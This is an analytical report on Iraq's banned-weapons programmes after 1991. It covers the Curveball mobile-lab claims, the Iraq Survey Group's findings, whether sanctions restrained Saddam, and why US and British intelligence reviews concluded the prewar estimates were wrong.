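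Staff at the Al Kindi veterinary company suggested that the trailers made hydrogen. A second team of experts then examined the trailers and did not rule out either hydrogen or biological agent production. On 27 May a further inspection team concluded that the trailer, as configured, could not be used to produce biological agents, according to a declassified Defense Intelligence Agency report (2003). The next day the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a joint paper presenting the trailers as mobile weapons plants. The agencies called the first trailer "strikingly similar" to what a chemical engineer had described, and acknowledged that Powell's account had relied mainly on the same man.

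The engineer was Curveball. When officials showed him photographs of the trailers, he pointed out parts that he said resembled those in the mobile plants he had described. Because his story had helped to identify the trailers as weapons plants, their apparent confirmation of it was not independent. An independent test had to examine what the equipment itself could do.

OODA Loop (2003) reported that by August most of the Defense Intelligence Agency's engineering experts thought the equipment's most likely use was making hydrogen for weather balloons. Iraqi scientists had said that the army used such balloons in artillery practice, and the May paper had dismissed this as a "cover story". The Iraq Survey Group had fermentation specialists compare the two explanations. It concluded that the makers had almost certainly built the equipment only to generate hydrogen and that it would have been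 impractical for biological weapons.

### Checking the story on the ground

The Iraq Survey Group identified nearly 90 people who might have been involved in the mobile programme or connected with its sites, and questioned more than 60. None provided evidence that the programme had existed. Some were evasive, and the group could not tell whether they were hiding mobile plants or something else. Their denials alone would therefore not have established that there was no programme.

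The buildings provided better evidence. Investigators made six visits to Djerf al-Nadaf, southeast of Baghdad, where Curveball had said trailers drove in and out through the ends of a warehouse. The ends were continuous sheet metal with no sign of ever having had doors. Two-metre walls blocked the way to them, and the group determined that these walls were standing by 1997, when a unit was supposedly inside. At a second site, the doorways were too low for trailers of the size he had described. Three other sites had room for mobile plants but showed no trace of them, and looters had destroyed the sixth.

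The seed programme was genuine. Its engineers had considered a mobile version before choosing fixed machines. Curveball had worked for the design centre that ran it, which explains why he could name real people and places. But the supposed designers of the mobile plants did not know him. His former supervisors, friends and relatives said the centre had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. Travel records showed he was out of Iraq at the time of the 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed.

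By the end of October 2003, the CIA analysts who had investigated Curveball in Iraq considered his reporting "all false". Their managers were slow to accept this. Some wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first, and others wanted to question Curveball directly. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not or would not explain the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. The agency suspected that he had invented the story to gain permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had prompted him to do so.

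### The doubt that remained in 2005

Exposing Curveball did not prove that Iraq had no mobile plant. The Iraq Survey Group's case against one rested on interviews, site visits and the lack of any documents or suitable equipment. Duelfer wrote in a March 2005 note, published by the group, that any future surprise would most likely be biological, because such work needs smaller facilities and leaves fewer signs than other weapons programmes. He thought it possible but "very unlikely" that a mobile capability remained undiscovered.

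Duelfer's main reason was that someone involved in the programmes would probably have told investigators about anything that survived. He made the same argument about reports that Iraq had moved weapons materials to Syria, saying that "someone would have told something to us", according to Kerr. The group's site visits had ended in November 2004 because of the violence, so by then he was relying more on witnesses than on new searches.

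The argument is strong against a programme as large as Curveball's seven plants, which would have needed many drivers, guards, technicians and suppliers, but weaker against a laboratory with a handful of staff who might all fear prosecution. One Iraqi official kept bacteria from the old programme until investigators recovered them in 2003. For twelve years, through every UN inspection, Taha's group hid where it had dumped its anthrax, but it revealed the location within months of the regime's fall.

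## Whether the controls prevented rearmament

The nuclear, chemical, biological and missile cases compare as follows.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the UN controlled | Weapons-usable material, enrichment equipment and dual-use goods such as high-strength aluminium tubes | Agents, precursors and dual-use plant | Agents and dual-use equipment such as fermentors | Missiles with a range above 150 km, and their parts |
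| What Iraq sought abroad after 1991 | Tubes for rockets, magnet-making equipment, a balancing machine; no known attempt to buy uranium | Laboratory equipment, some chemicals, a propellant plant; no known bulk order for nerve agent precursors | Two large fermentor plants from Russia in 1995 | Engines, guidance parts, foreign engineers, North Korean missiles |
| What it obtained | Some magnet-making equipment; foreign authorities seized a large shipment of tubes | Equipment, some chemicals and the propellant plant | Neither fermentor plant; it built its own fermentors | Hundreds of engines, guidance equipment and advice; no complete long-range missile |
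| What the Iraq Survey Group found | No concerted effort to restart; ability to build a bomb decaying since 1991 | No production since 1991; mustard possible within months | Programme abandoned in late 1995; an elementary one possible within weeks or months | A missile beyond the limit in service; designs for ranges up to 1,000 km |

### Blocked, deterred or out of reach

Iraq may have failed to rearm because others stopped it, because Saddam chose not to try while he feared detection or wanted the sanctions lifted, or because it could not have succeeded anyway. How much the controls contributed depends on which of these reasons applied.

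There are few clear examples of a control stopping Iraq. In the best one, Russia never issued an export licence for the two fermentor plants. But Saddam gave up the biological programme later the same year for other reasons, so the missing licence may have made no difference. The seizure of the aluminium tubes in 2001 stopped a purchase for an ordinary rocket. North Korea backed away from further missile deals, but nobody established why. Security Council members held up billions of dollars' worth of civilian contracts, but the ISG did not show that Iraq had meant any of those goods for weapons.

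Investigators found almost no attempts to import goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Duelfer told senators on 6 October 2004 that foreign sellers had certainly helped Iraq's missile work and its industry in general, but that his group had seen no imports dedicated to a nuclear, chemical or biological programme. His testimony is printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). The controls cannot be credited with blocking imports that Iraq never attempted. They may still have deterred some, since a factory manager who expects a refusal may not bother to apply, but showing this would require evidence of what Iraqis expected.

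Some evidence suggests that the controls restrained Iraq. Senator Jack Reed asked Duelfer why Saddam, if he was set on rebuilding, had not hidden a little of the old material. "He wanted to get out of sanctions," Duelfer answered. Saddam had tried to keep his experts and a few hard-to-replace items, but only where this did not interfere with that aim. Tariq Aziz told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam repeatedly ordered his ministers to stay out of work on banned weapons. Huwaysh, the head of the MIC, said that after Husayn Kamil defected in 1995, the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors put a representative in every ministry and company, and that these representatives halted purchases and research that might break the UN resolutions.

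A former MIC employee said he had to sign a statement in 1993 acknowledging that he must obey the UN restrictions and that the penalty for disobedience was death. He signed another a year or two later and a third in 1999. If he remembered the last date correctly, the regime probably wanted its staff to comply and was not just trying to impress inspectors, since there were none in Iraq that year.

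In those same years, though, other MIC engineers were designing missiles that plainly broke the restrictions. Ja'far, the former head of the nuclear programme, recalled Saddam saying several times that ballistic missiles were not weapons of mass destruction and that the UN should not restrict them. Duelfer suggested that Saddam also had a practical reason to start with missiles, which take years to develop. Iraq had built its chemical and biological warheads within months in 1990 and 1991, so that work could wait until sanctions ended. Iraq did little work on warheads, and Duelfer thought Saddam had deliberately held back. This contrast is some of the best evidence for deterrence, because Saddam had the same money and smugglers available for every programme but took risks with missiles that he avoided with the other weapons.

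The nuclear programme was also largely out of reach. Duelfer told the senators that a bomb programme needs thousands of knowledgeable people, a chemical weapons programme hundreds, and a biological one perhaps a couple of dozen. Saddam could not keep thousands of nuclear specialists in practice for twelve years without a programme to work on, though he could keep a couple of dozen biologists employed. If he had ordered a bomb in 1999, his engineers would have needed years to produce one, but they would not have needed years to make mustard gas. Iraq's nuclear weakness was partly a result of the controls, because the IAEA had dismantled the old programme.

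### What Saddam meant to do after sanctions

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered. It judged that he would have concentrated on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and worked towards a nuclear capability in stages. Saddam made the important decisions himself, so this was a judgement about one man's intentions. When Duelfer once asked Aziz why Iraq had invaded Kuwait before it had a nuclear weapon, Aziz more or less shrugged and pointed to the picture of Saddam on the wall.

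Saddam had reasons to want the weapons back. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's infantry in the 1980s and that missile attacks on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. He also thought that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. In March of that year, with coalition troops still in Iraq, his helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Shia rebels around Karbala. Kamil had first asked for VX, but none was ready. Officials then ruled out mustard because it lingers and the coalition would have been more likely to detect it.

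These experiences explain why Saddam might have wanted to rearm. The group found no written plan to do so and no officials assigned to make one, so it relied mainly on the men around him for evidence that he intended to.

| Witness | What he said | How he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Abd Hamid Mahmud, Saddam's secretary | Iraq would reacquire the weapons after sanctions | Said that Saddam had told him privately |
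| Tariq Aziz, deputy prime minister | Saddam was fully committed to getting a nuclear weapon, and given the opportunities of the 1980s would probably have resumed research | His own judgement |
| Taha Yasin Ramadan, vice president | Iraq could suspend its programmes only briefly, unless it found another counterweight to Iran | His own judgement |
| Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, former head of the nuclear programme | Saddam would rebuild every kind of weapon | Inference; he never heard Saddam say so explicitly |
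| Two senior scientists | The programmes would resume and expand when the inspectors left | Heard Husayn Kamil say so in a speech in 1993 |

Only Mahmud claimed to have heard of the intention from Saddam, and the group reported his evidence in different ways. In one passage Saddam "privately told him" that Iraq would reacquire the weapons, while in another Saddam only "implied" it. In a statement written in custody, Mahmud gave his own estimate that a secret revival was possible if sanctions and UN monitoring both ended. As for Kamil's forecast, the inspectors did leave in 1998, but the programmes did not resume. Kamil was dead by then, and he had made the forecast to an audience of weapons scientists in 1993, perhaps to keep up their spirits.

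At the hearing Senator Carl Levin called the discussion of Saddam's future intentions speculation. Duelfer objected that his group had drawn its conclusions from people it had questioned directly, including Saddam. His objection has some force, because Aziz, Ramadan and Ja'far had different careers and interests, and hardly any senior Iraqi thought that Saddam had given up the weapons for good. But they had all survived by guessing what Saddam wanted, and their guesses could be wrong. In 2003 many Iraqi generals believed in a secret plan to defend Baghdad with chemical weapons that did not exist, so senior Iraqis could also have been mistaken about what Saddam would do in five years' time.

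The witnesses were also prisoners, some of whom expected to stand trial, and they had nothing to lose by attributing the plans to Saddam. One of the key findings, that Saddam aspired to a nuclear capability "irrespective of international pressure and the resulting economic risks", goes further than any witness did. It is hard to reconcile with another key finding, that he avoided starting any programme because it might endanger his progress against the sanctions. According to Ja'far, Iraq's only preparation for a revival was to keep its scientists from leaving. The testimony makes it likely that Saddam wanted the weapons back, but does not show that he had decided what to build or when.

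### The recordings and the FBI interviews

The regime's recordings weaken Duelfer's argument that a leader who ruled by hints would leave no explicit orders. The Iraq Survey Group wrote that officials taped high-level meetings "almost obsessively". On a tape probably made in the second week of January 1991, Saddam asked for someone to close the door and then discussed germ warfare in detail. He wanted biological and chemical warheads given to the units that would fire them, and he named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the cities of Israel as targets. When Kamil told him that some agents stayed potent for many years, Saddam asked for that kind.

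Saddam could evidently be very explicit when he wanted something done. His silence after 1991 is therefore some evidence, though weaker because he had more reason to be careful once UN inspectors were hunting for documents. In March 2005 translators were still working through a large collection of tapes from meetings he had chaired. Transcripts from the 1990s that the Associated Press described in 2006 show him exasperated with the inspectors and insisting to his aides that Iraq had nothing hidden. On another captured tape, which is undated, he showed an interest in nuclear weapons but gave no instructions, arguing that their spread in Asia would make it harder for America and Europe to press any one country to stop.

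The ISG and the FBI relied on the same interviews with Saddam, all conducted by one agent, George Piro, so the FBI's notes are not an independent check on what the ISG learned from him. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published those notes in 2009. On 11 June 2004, Piro asked Saddam how Iraq would have dealt with Iran after sanctions. Saddam said he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. Piro suggested that Iraq would have needed to rebuild its own banned weapons, and Saddam said that Iraq would have done what was necessary.

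Piro later said on American television that Saddam had intended to restart all the programmes. Duelfer told the senators that Saddam had promised to do whatever it took to offset Iran, "clearly implying" that he would match its nuclear capabilities. The notes give less support for such an intention. In them, the questioner raised the subject of rebuilding, and Saddam neither accepted nor rejected it. Saddam also had a motive to sound resolute, since he cared greatly about how history would remember him and had little else to gain from the conversations.

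His remark about a security agreement has some support from before the war. Senior Iraqis approached Duelfer and his chief at UNSCOM several times between 1994 and 1998 to offer a dialogue with Washington. Some said informally that Iraq might give up its weapons programmes and ambitions if it had a security relationship with the United States. They may only have been bargaining, but if they meant it, Saddam's wish to rearm depended partly on whether he had any other protection against Iran.

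### Fear of Iran and the question of a bluff

Captured documents and the position of Saddam's army provide much firmer evidence that he feared Iran. Most Iraqi ground forces faced the Iranian border throughout the sanctions. A committee that coordinated the intelligence services advised in October 2001 that Iran would remain Iraq's foremost enemy, and a former officer said the main service had 150 people working on Iran. In January 2003, as an American invasion force gathered, the defence ministry held a conference for 200 senior officers, with the threat from Iranian weapons as a main subject.

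No Iraqi decision-maker told the Iraq Survey Group that he had considered Iran or Israel an imminent danger at any time between 1991 and 2003. Iraq's generals thought that Iran's forces were poorly prepared, and they expected to see any mobilisation coming. A leader who expects trouble in ten years can wait two or three years to rearm if he thinks sanctions will have ended by then.

Saddam told Piro that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might still have banned weapons, in order to deter Iran. In a speech in June 2000, he said that nobody could expect Iraq to give up its rifle and live with a sword while its neighbours kept their rifles. He later said, when asked, that Iran was one of the intended audiences. He also compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm, because they would show an enemy where Iraq was weak.

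There are good reasons to doubt that Saddam had a settled policy of bluffing about banned weapons. For years, Iraq officially denied having any. Ali Hasan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak but never spoke of deception as a policy, and the former minister of higher education never heard him talk openly of bluffing. Saddam gave the bluff as his explanation only after his capture, when it made a ruinous misunderstanding look like a clever strategy. Koblentz and Braut-Hegghammer also explain Iraq's obstruction without assuming a bluff.

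Saddam may well have welcomed the doubt about his weapons without having planned it. He had reason not to look defenceless, and ambiguous speeches did him little harm until 2002. Whether he was bluffing matters for judging the controls, because a bluff would have given him a motive to make inspections look less successful than they were. If he was not bluffing, most of the obstruction was a by-product of secrecy and fear, and we can infer little from it about what he wanted the weapons for.

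### Why Iraq held back when the inspectors were gone

The years from December 1998 to November 2002 come closest to an experiment on what restrained Iraq. Inspectors were out of the country, illicit income was rising fast, and the smuggling network was working well, yet Iraq did not restart its nuclear, chemical or biological programmes.

Inspections on the ground therefore cannot fully explain why Iraq did not rearm, since a regime restrained only by on-site monitoring would have started again in 1999. Inspectors had most of their effect earlier, by destroying plants and stocks up to 1996 and by showing Saddam how much they could uncover. Some of that effect may have lasted after they left, because they might come back.

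Lack of money does not explain why Iraq did not resume making chemical weapons in these years either. Iraq was short of money in the early 1990s and cut its military spending sharply, but by 2001 the Military Industrialization Commission had hundreds of millions of dollars and spent some of it on missiles. Mustard gas would have been cheap by comparison. Import controls could have blocked the precursors for nerve agents, but Iraq apparently never tried to buy them in bulk. Industrial decay held back the nuclear programme, but the chemical industry was recovering.

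The threat of force was weaker than one might expect. Saddam came to believe that the four days of American and British bombing in December 1998 were the worst the West would do to him. An Iraqi later told Duelfer that Baghdad would have ended the inspections sooner if it had known the Americans planned nothing more. Saddam thought the United States was too afraid of casualties to invade, and according to the Iraq Survey Group he realized how much American policy had changed only after President Bush's State of the Union speech in January 2002. By the end of that year, the troops on his border strongly influenced him and help explain why he readmitted inspectors and began destroying missiles, but they cannot explain his restraint in 1999 or 2000.

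Saddam's own priorities are another possible explanation for why Iraq did not rebuild its banned weapons. He no longer expected the Security Council to lift the sanctions as a reward for compliance, but he did expect them to crumble. He needed France, Russia and Syria to keep arguing his case, and they could hardly have done so if Iraq had been caught making nerve gas. The ISG reasoned that starting any programme, "conspicuous or otherwise", would have put this progress at risk. This explanation therefore still depends on sanctions, because Saddam put escaping the embargo first only while it was in force.

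This explanation fits the evidence best, but it would be hard to distinguish from another, that Saddam may have felt no urgency. In these years he asked only occasional questions about banned weapons, and when Huwaysh told him in 1999 how long a mustard production line would take, he let the matter drop. He often backed fanciful military inventions that scientists brought him, but none involved banned weapons. If he felt no urgency, even fairly weak controls would have been enough to restrain him, though they might have failed against a leader in a hurry.

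### Were the sanctions working or collapsing?

A few months before the Duelfer report, the sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2004) that the much-criticised embargo had succeeded. They wrote that it had pushed Iraq into accepting inspections, kept most of its oil revenue out of Saddam's hands and blocked imports he needed to rebuild his forces. They also thought that the revised sanctions of 2002 had restored agreement in the Security Council, and that the Council could have kept the arms restrictions in place indefinitely.

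The Bush administration interpreted the evidence very differently. Kerr reported that on 7 October 2004, the day after Duelfer testified, President Bush said Saddam had "retained the knowledge, the materials, the means and the intent" to produce banned weapons. *Iraq Weapons Hunt Ends; Other Investigations Continue* (Arms Control Today, 2005) reports that in January 2005 Bush's counsellor Dan Bartlett spoke of capabilities that Iraq could have turned on at "a moment's notice". Officials often added that Saddam would have used these capabilities once sanctions ended.

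Bartlett's phrase might fit a first small batch of mustard gas, but it was wrong for nerve agents and badly wrong for nuclear weapons. Saddam's ambitions also didn't match Iraq's capabilities. He was most ambitious about nuclear weapons, which Iraq was least able to make, and apparently had no plans for biological weapons, which Iraq could have made soonest.

The administration had a better case on the state of the sanctions. Duelfer said that they had been weakening since about 1997 and were in "free fall" before September 2001. Senator John McCain asked whether there had been a status quo for the United States to keep, and Duelfer agreed that restraints on Saddam had been steadily deteriorating. Washington had tried and failed to curb Iraq's oil trade through the reopened Syrian pipeline. In the Security Council in June 2001, Russia demanded looser sanctions and a concrete signal about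 when they would end. Hundreds of companies attended the Baghdad trade fair that November, two months after the September 11 attacks.

Yet Iraq had much less power over the Council than this suggests. Saddam tried several times to gain leverage by withholding oil. He halted exports in late 1999 to prevent a new resolution on inspections and sanctions, but the Council adopted it anyway. He halted them again in June 2001, when the Americans and British proposed to narrow the sanctions, but this time the oil price fell, from $25 a barrel in May to $23 in July, and he resumed sales in August. The Council agreed on the revised system the next year. By the time of the invasion nobody was seriously discussing an end to sanctions. Kerr points out that the Council members who opposed the war wanted to keep the sanctions and extend the inspections.

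Lopez and Cortright's argument was weaker on imports. They wrote before the ISG had published its accounts of the smuggling, which show that engines, guidance equipment and conventional arms reached Iraq in quantity. They were right about Saddam's behaviour. Duelfer told Senator Mark Pryor that sanctions had limited what Iraq could import, particularly in the early years, and had changed what Saddam did, because he wanted above all to be rid of them. Duelfer also agreed with Levin that Saddam had chosen not to have the weapons.

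Duelfer nevertheless thought that this could not have lasted, for two reasons. First, the sanctions had been decaying before September 2001, and he doubted that they would still have existed in 2004 without the attacks. This is a plausible guess, but governments in 2003 were making their decisions after the attacks had happened and the Council had toughened its line. His second reason applied to 2003 itself. Saddam had let the inspectors back in because he was isolated, his income was falling and an army was assembling around him, and no government could keep such an army there for long.

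Reed suggested that the inspections could at least have continued for several more months, long enough to settle many of the questions about Iraq's weapons. "I am not sure I can answer that question, sir," Duelfer replied. Pryor asked whether other countries could have recommitted to sanctions and closed the gaps. Duelfer said he was not in a position to answer that either, but he asked the senators to consider what sanctions had done to Iraq's people. He had watched the country's middle class, health system and public works decay through the 1990s. This harm was also one reason the sanctions were hard to sustain, because an embargo that hurts civilians so badly loses support abroad, and Saddam exploited their suffering.

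The erosion of sanctions gave Saddam good reason to delay rearming, an effect neither side in this dispute mentioned. While sanctions were weakening but still in force, he could buy most of what he wanted and hope to be free of them soon. He might have lost both that access and that hope if a weapons programme had been discovered. The risk of rearmament would have been greatest after the embargo ended, when he no longer gained anything by waiting.

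### Could monitoring have continued without sanctions?

On paper, UN monitoring would have continued, since the Council had set no end date for it. Kerr and Arms Control Today noted that Duelfer did not address whether such monitoring would have prevented rearmament, although the administration's argument depended on the answer. When Mahmud called a secret revival possible, he too was assuming that UN monitoring would end.

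Kerr quoted a March 2004 opinion from David Kay, Duelfer's predecessor, that monitoring would have detected a restarted nuclear programme, the industrial production of missiles or any other large-scale revival. Kay thought it would not have stopped small-scale cheating with chemical or biological weapons, and might have missed missiles that Iraq imported whole. His opinion fits the record of the inspectors, who judged Iraq's nuclear programme correctly within months in 2003 but had taken years to expose Al Hakam.

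Timing supports the same conclusion. Reviving the nuclear program would have taken years, giving the Security Council time to notice and argue about a response, but reviving a chemical or biological program could have been much quicker.

Getting Iraq to accept permanent monitoring was harder. Iraq refused until November 1993, and it did not pass the Council's required law against weapons work until February 2003. The Iraq Survey Group explained that Iraqi leaders associated inspectors with sanctions and saw no reason to have one without the other. Once the oil ban was lifted, the Council would have lost its main reward for cooperation and needed another way to respond if Iraq shut the inspectors out. The Council had a poor record of responding to defiance, as Iraq had faced no further penalty for ignoring the 1999 resolution that created UNMOVIC.

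Restoring full sanctions would have required a new vote, which France, Russia or China could veto. Some of them would also have had money at stake. In 1997, for example, Iraq signed a $12 billion deal with Russia that was to start when sanctions ended. The UNMOVIC resolution had offered a way around the veto by proposing to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated, with a Council vote required for each renewal. The United States or Britain could have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal, and Iraq's friends on the Council could not have prevented it.

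Iraq rejected the offer, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Saddam preferred to wait for the sanctions to collapse, since he would then have had no obligations to the Council. He might have accepted if fewer neighbouring countries had been buying Iraqi oil outside the UN's account. Even if he had, the need to renew the suspension every four months would have made foreign companies wary of long contracts, and governments that wanted the trade would have pressed the Council to make the suspension permanent.

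## Why intelligence agencies did not believe that Iraq had disarmed

The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 never seriously weighed the risks of monitoring a disarmed country, because their intelligence agencies had told them that Iraq was still armed. Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed its weapons, and inspectors who searched for them from November 2002 found very little. Between 2004 and 2016, five official reviews in the United States and Britain tried to explain the agencies' mistake.

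### What the reviews blamed

The US Senate reported first. For the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), staff interviewed more than 200 people and went through tens of thousands of pages. They tried to ignore postwar findings until they had finished with the prewar material, so that they would see it as the analysts had. The committee concluded that most of the major judgements in the October 2002 NIE, though not those on missiles, either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

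The committee blamed "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for people adjusting their opinions to the supposed consensus of their group. One exchange suggests that this continued after the war. In late October 2003 the staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their prewar analysis. The agencies replied that they were working on the request and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting the analysis. They delivered the contradictory material later, in November.

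A British committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its review in the same month as the Senate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee found that the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had relied too heavily on doubtful human sources and had not checked their reports properly. The Acronym Institute noted that British officials had since withdrawn key claims as unreliable, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

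The WMD Commission, also known as the Robb-Silberman Commission after its two chairmen, reported to President Bush in March 2005. In their covering letter, the chairmen wrote that the agencies had told the president what they believed but were "simply wrong." The CIA examined its own reading of Iraqi behaviour in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret paper of January 2006 that the National Security Archive (2012) spent almost six years getting released. The British public inquiry into the war published the Chilcot report in 2016.

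| Review | Subject | What it mainly blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | American prewar intelligence | Group think, unstated uncertainty, lack of sources in Iraq, poor management |
| Butler review, 2004 | British intelligence on banned weapons | Poorly checked human sources; warnings left out of the public dossier |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | American prewar intelligence, compared with the ISG's findings | Thin collection, untested assumptions, doubts that never reached policymakers |
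| CIA, *Misreading Intentions*, 2006 | How analysts read Iraq's reaction to inspections | Failure to see events from the regime's point of view |
| Chilcot report, 2016 | Britain's part in the war | Overconfident intelligence; leaders who dismissed the remaining doubts and went to war before they had exhausted diplomacy |

These five reviews agree on a good deal, but they were not all independent. The WMD Commission, for example, drew on both the Senate's work and Butler's. The reviews' instructions also affected whom they blamed. The Senate committee postponed the question of how politicians had used the intelligence, so its 2004 report was mainly about the agencies.

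All five also knew that Iraq had turned out to have no active programmes. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the American failure in detail, reviewed the Chilcot report in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017). He pointed out that if Saddam had been found to have active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had failed to examine their assumptions. His point is a useful check on the explanations that follow, because some of the same habits must also have produced correct estimates that nobody investigated.

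### The shock of 1991

The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 partly because they had missed so much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. In 1994 their joint committee on nuclear intelligence agreed that Iraq was "determined to covertly reconstitute" the nuclear programme but had not yet begun, and that it would try hard to hide the work when it did. This forecast was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it led analysts to expect very little evidence even if the work had restarted, so finding little did not reassure them much.

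The 2002 estimate warned in its introduction that limited information had once led the agencies to underestimate Saddam. The agencies had also been criticized for failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks of September 2001, and the Senate committee thought this criticism had probably strengthened their bias. Analysts in 2002 had good reason to think that they would be blamed more for underestimating Iraq again than for overestimating it.

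The CIA review *Misreading Intentions* says, in a passage that Time reprinted, that once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge weighs heavily in everything an observer later concludes about it. It should, but it is hard to say in advance what evidence would be enough to outweigh it, and nobody at the agencies seems to have done so for Iraq.

### From a hypothesis to a presumption

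The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for supposing that Iraq had kept some weapons, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and failed to account for old stocks. But it found that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts who took it for granted accepted evidence they should have recognised as weak.

After the inspectors left in 1998, analysts expected Iraq to restart its weapons programmes and looked for signs of it, an approach that the Senate committee called "a hypothesis in search of evidence". They found signs easily, because Iraq was buying dual-use goods, repairing old plants and employing scientists who had once made weapons, as it would have done whether or not it was restarting the programmes.

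Analysts argued that Iraq would not buy goods secretly through front companies if it wanted them for legitimate purposes. But colleagues who followed the Oil-for-Food programme knew that Iraq also used front companies to buy purely civilian goods, because UN approval was slow and uncertain and Iraqi managers could more easily take a cut from deals the UN did not review. The use of a front company was therefore a sign that Iraq was evading sanctions, which was already well known, but not that the goods were meant for weapons.

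The presumption also determined what the agencies looked for. The officers who recruited spies had instructions from managers to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it hid its stocks. The Senate committee saw no instructions to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons at all.

Intelligence agencies have procedures for challenging an assumption, such as a "red team" that argues the opposite case. The committee found no sign that anyone had used such a procedure on the basic question of whether Iraq had active programmes. The nearest thing was a study of the aluminium tubes by outside contractors, who received their information only from the CIA and finished in one day.

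The NIE was rushed. Senators requested it in the second week of September 2002, and the drafters started from passages in existing papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September, met analysts from the other agencies for a day, and had the document approved on 1 October. Officials in charge of such estimates told the Senate staff that they would ideally have about three months. To save time, they skipped the usual panel of outside experts. A senior official of the National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates, defended this by saying that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view, although two government departments dissented on the tubes in the NIE itself.

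### The burden of proof

The Security Council's resolutions placed a burden of proof on Iraq. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, told the Council on 5 June 2003 that Iraq had to present the missing items or produce convincing evidence that they no longer existed (UN Security Council, *4768th meeting*, 2003). Otherwise, the world could not be confident that the old programmes had ended. But Blix also said that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because nobody can account for it.

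These statements are compatible, because Iraq's failure to prove its case gave the Council a reason to keep sanctions in place but, as with the missing bombs at Al Aziziyah, was a much weaker reason for an analyst to believe that the weapons existed. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had confused the two and had, in effect, required evidence that Iraq had no banned weapons before they would doubt that it had them.

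Iraq could hardly have met that demand, because it had destroyed the weapons in secret. Most of its remaining evidence was testimony from its own officials, and Blix warned that the nature of the regime cast doubt on every interview.

Even if Iraq still had the missing weapons, they might no longer have worked. A tonne of nerve agent unaccounted for in the 1990 records might have been partly or wholly unusable by 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), based on a comparison of the prewar estimates with the inspectors' findings, criticised analysts for not tracking how old stocks decay.

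### Denials and disclosures read as deception

*Misreading Intentions* is the only one of the five reviews devoted to how the Iraqi government saw events. It describes a pattern it calls "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq hid something until inspectors were about to expose it, then admitted only as much as it had to. After years of this, UN inspectors and Western analysts found it hard to trust any new Iraqi statement.

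The CIA reviewers now think that Iraq moved towards disclosure after Husayn Kamil defected in 1995, because it decided that it could no longer keep up widespread deception under sanctions. But its steps, which the reviewers call "clumsy but genuine", seemed to confirm to intelligence agencies that Iraq could and would conceal evidence.

When Iraq surrendered documents it had hidden, this showed that it had been concealing them, but also that it had fewer left to hide. Analysts gave great weight to the first conclusion and almost none to the second. Iraq was indeed secretive. One of the Iraq Survey Group's key findings, as reprinted by the Iraq Inquiry, was that Saddam reportedly wanted to obscure Iraq's refusal to reveal the nature of its weapons programmes and his intentions.

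According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, analysts and collectors assumed that a human source who denied that Iraq had banned weapons was lying or did not know, and they valued sources who reported continuing weapons work. A former manager on the CIA's Iraq weapons task force later said that the agency had tended to dismiss the deniers as repeating the official Iraqi line. Under that assumption, a source's denial could not lower an analyst's confidence that Iraq had weapons, even though false reports from a fabricator such as Curveball could easily raise it.

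### Few sources after 1998

Until 1998 the American agencies got much of their information about Iraq's weapons from the UN inspections. When the inspectors left that year, the agencies had no comparable source. The Senate committee found that after 1998 they had no human source reporting on banned weapons from inside Iraq. They relied instead on less direct sources, including foreign intelligence services whose informants they could not meet.

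When asked why the CIA had not sent an officer into Iraq, one official said that "it takes a rare officer who can go in" and survive scrutiny for long. The committee responded that such work should be normal for the CIA. It had found no evidence that the agency was short of money, so it attributed the problem to aversion to risk.

The WMD Commission was more forgiving. It accepted the Iraq Survey Group's finding that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy stocks, and thought that doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them. But a technician at a suspect factory could have reported what it was making without knowing about those decisions. Several such reports from different factories would have been useful, provided that analysts did not assume the technicians were unaware of hidden weapons work.

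Analysts became more confident over the four years after 1998, even though the loss of the inspectors had made American information much worse and should have made them less sure.

### How the doubts disappeared

The Senate committee judged the NIE by a rule it credited to Colin Powell, that analysts should tell policymakers what they know, what they don't know and what they think, and make clear which is which. Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 war. They also knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors and was trying to import dual-use goods. They did not know whether it had kept any old weapons or what it wanted the goods for. They thought it had kept weapons and was making more, and in the NIE they wrote that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons".

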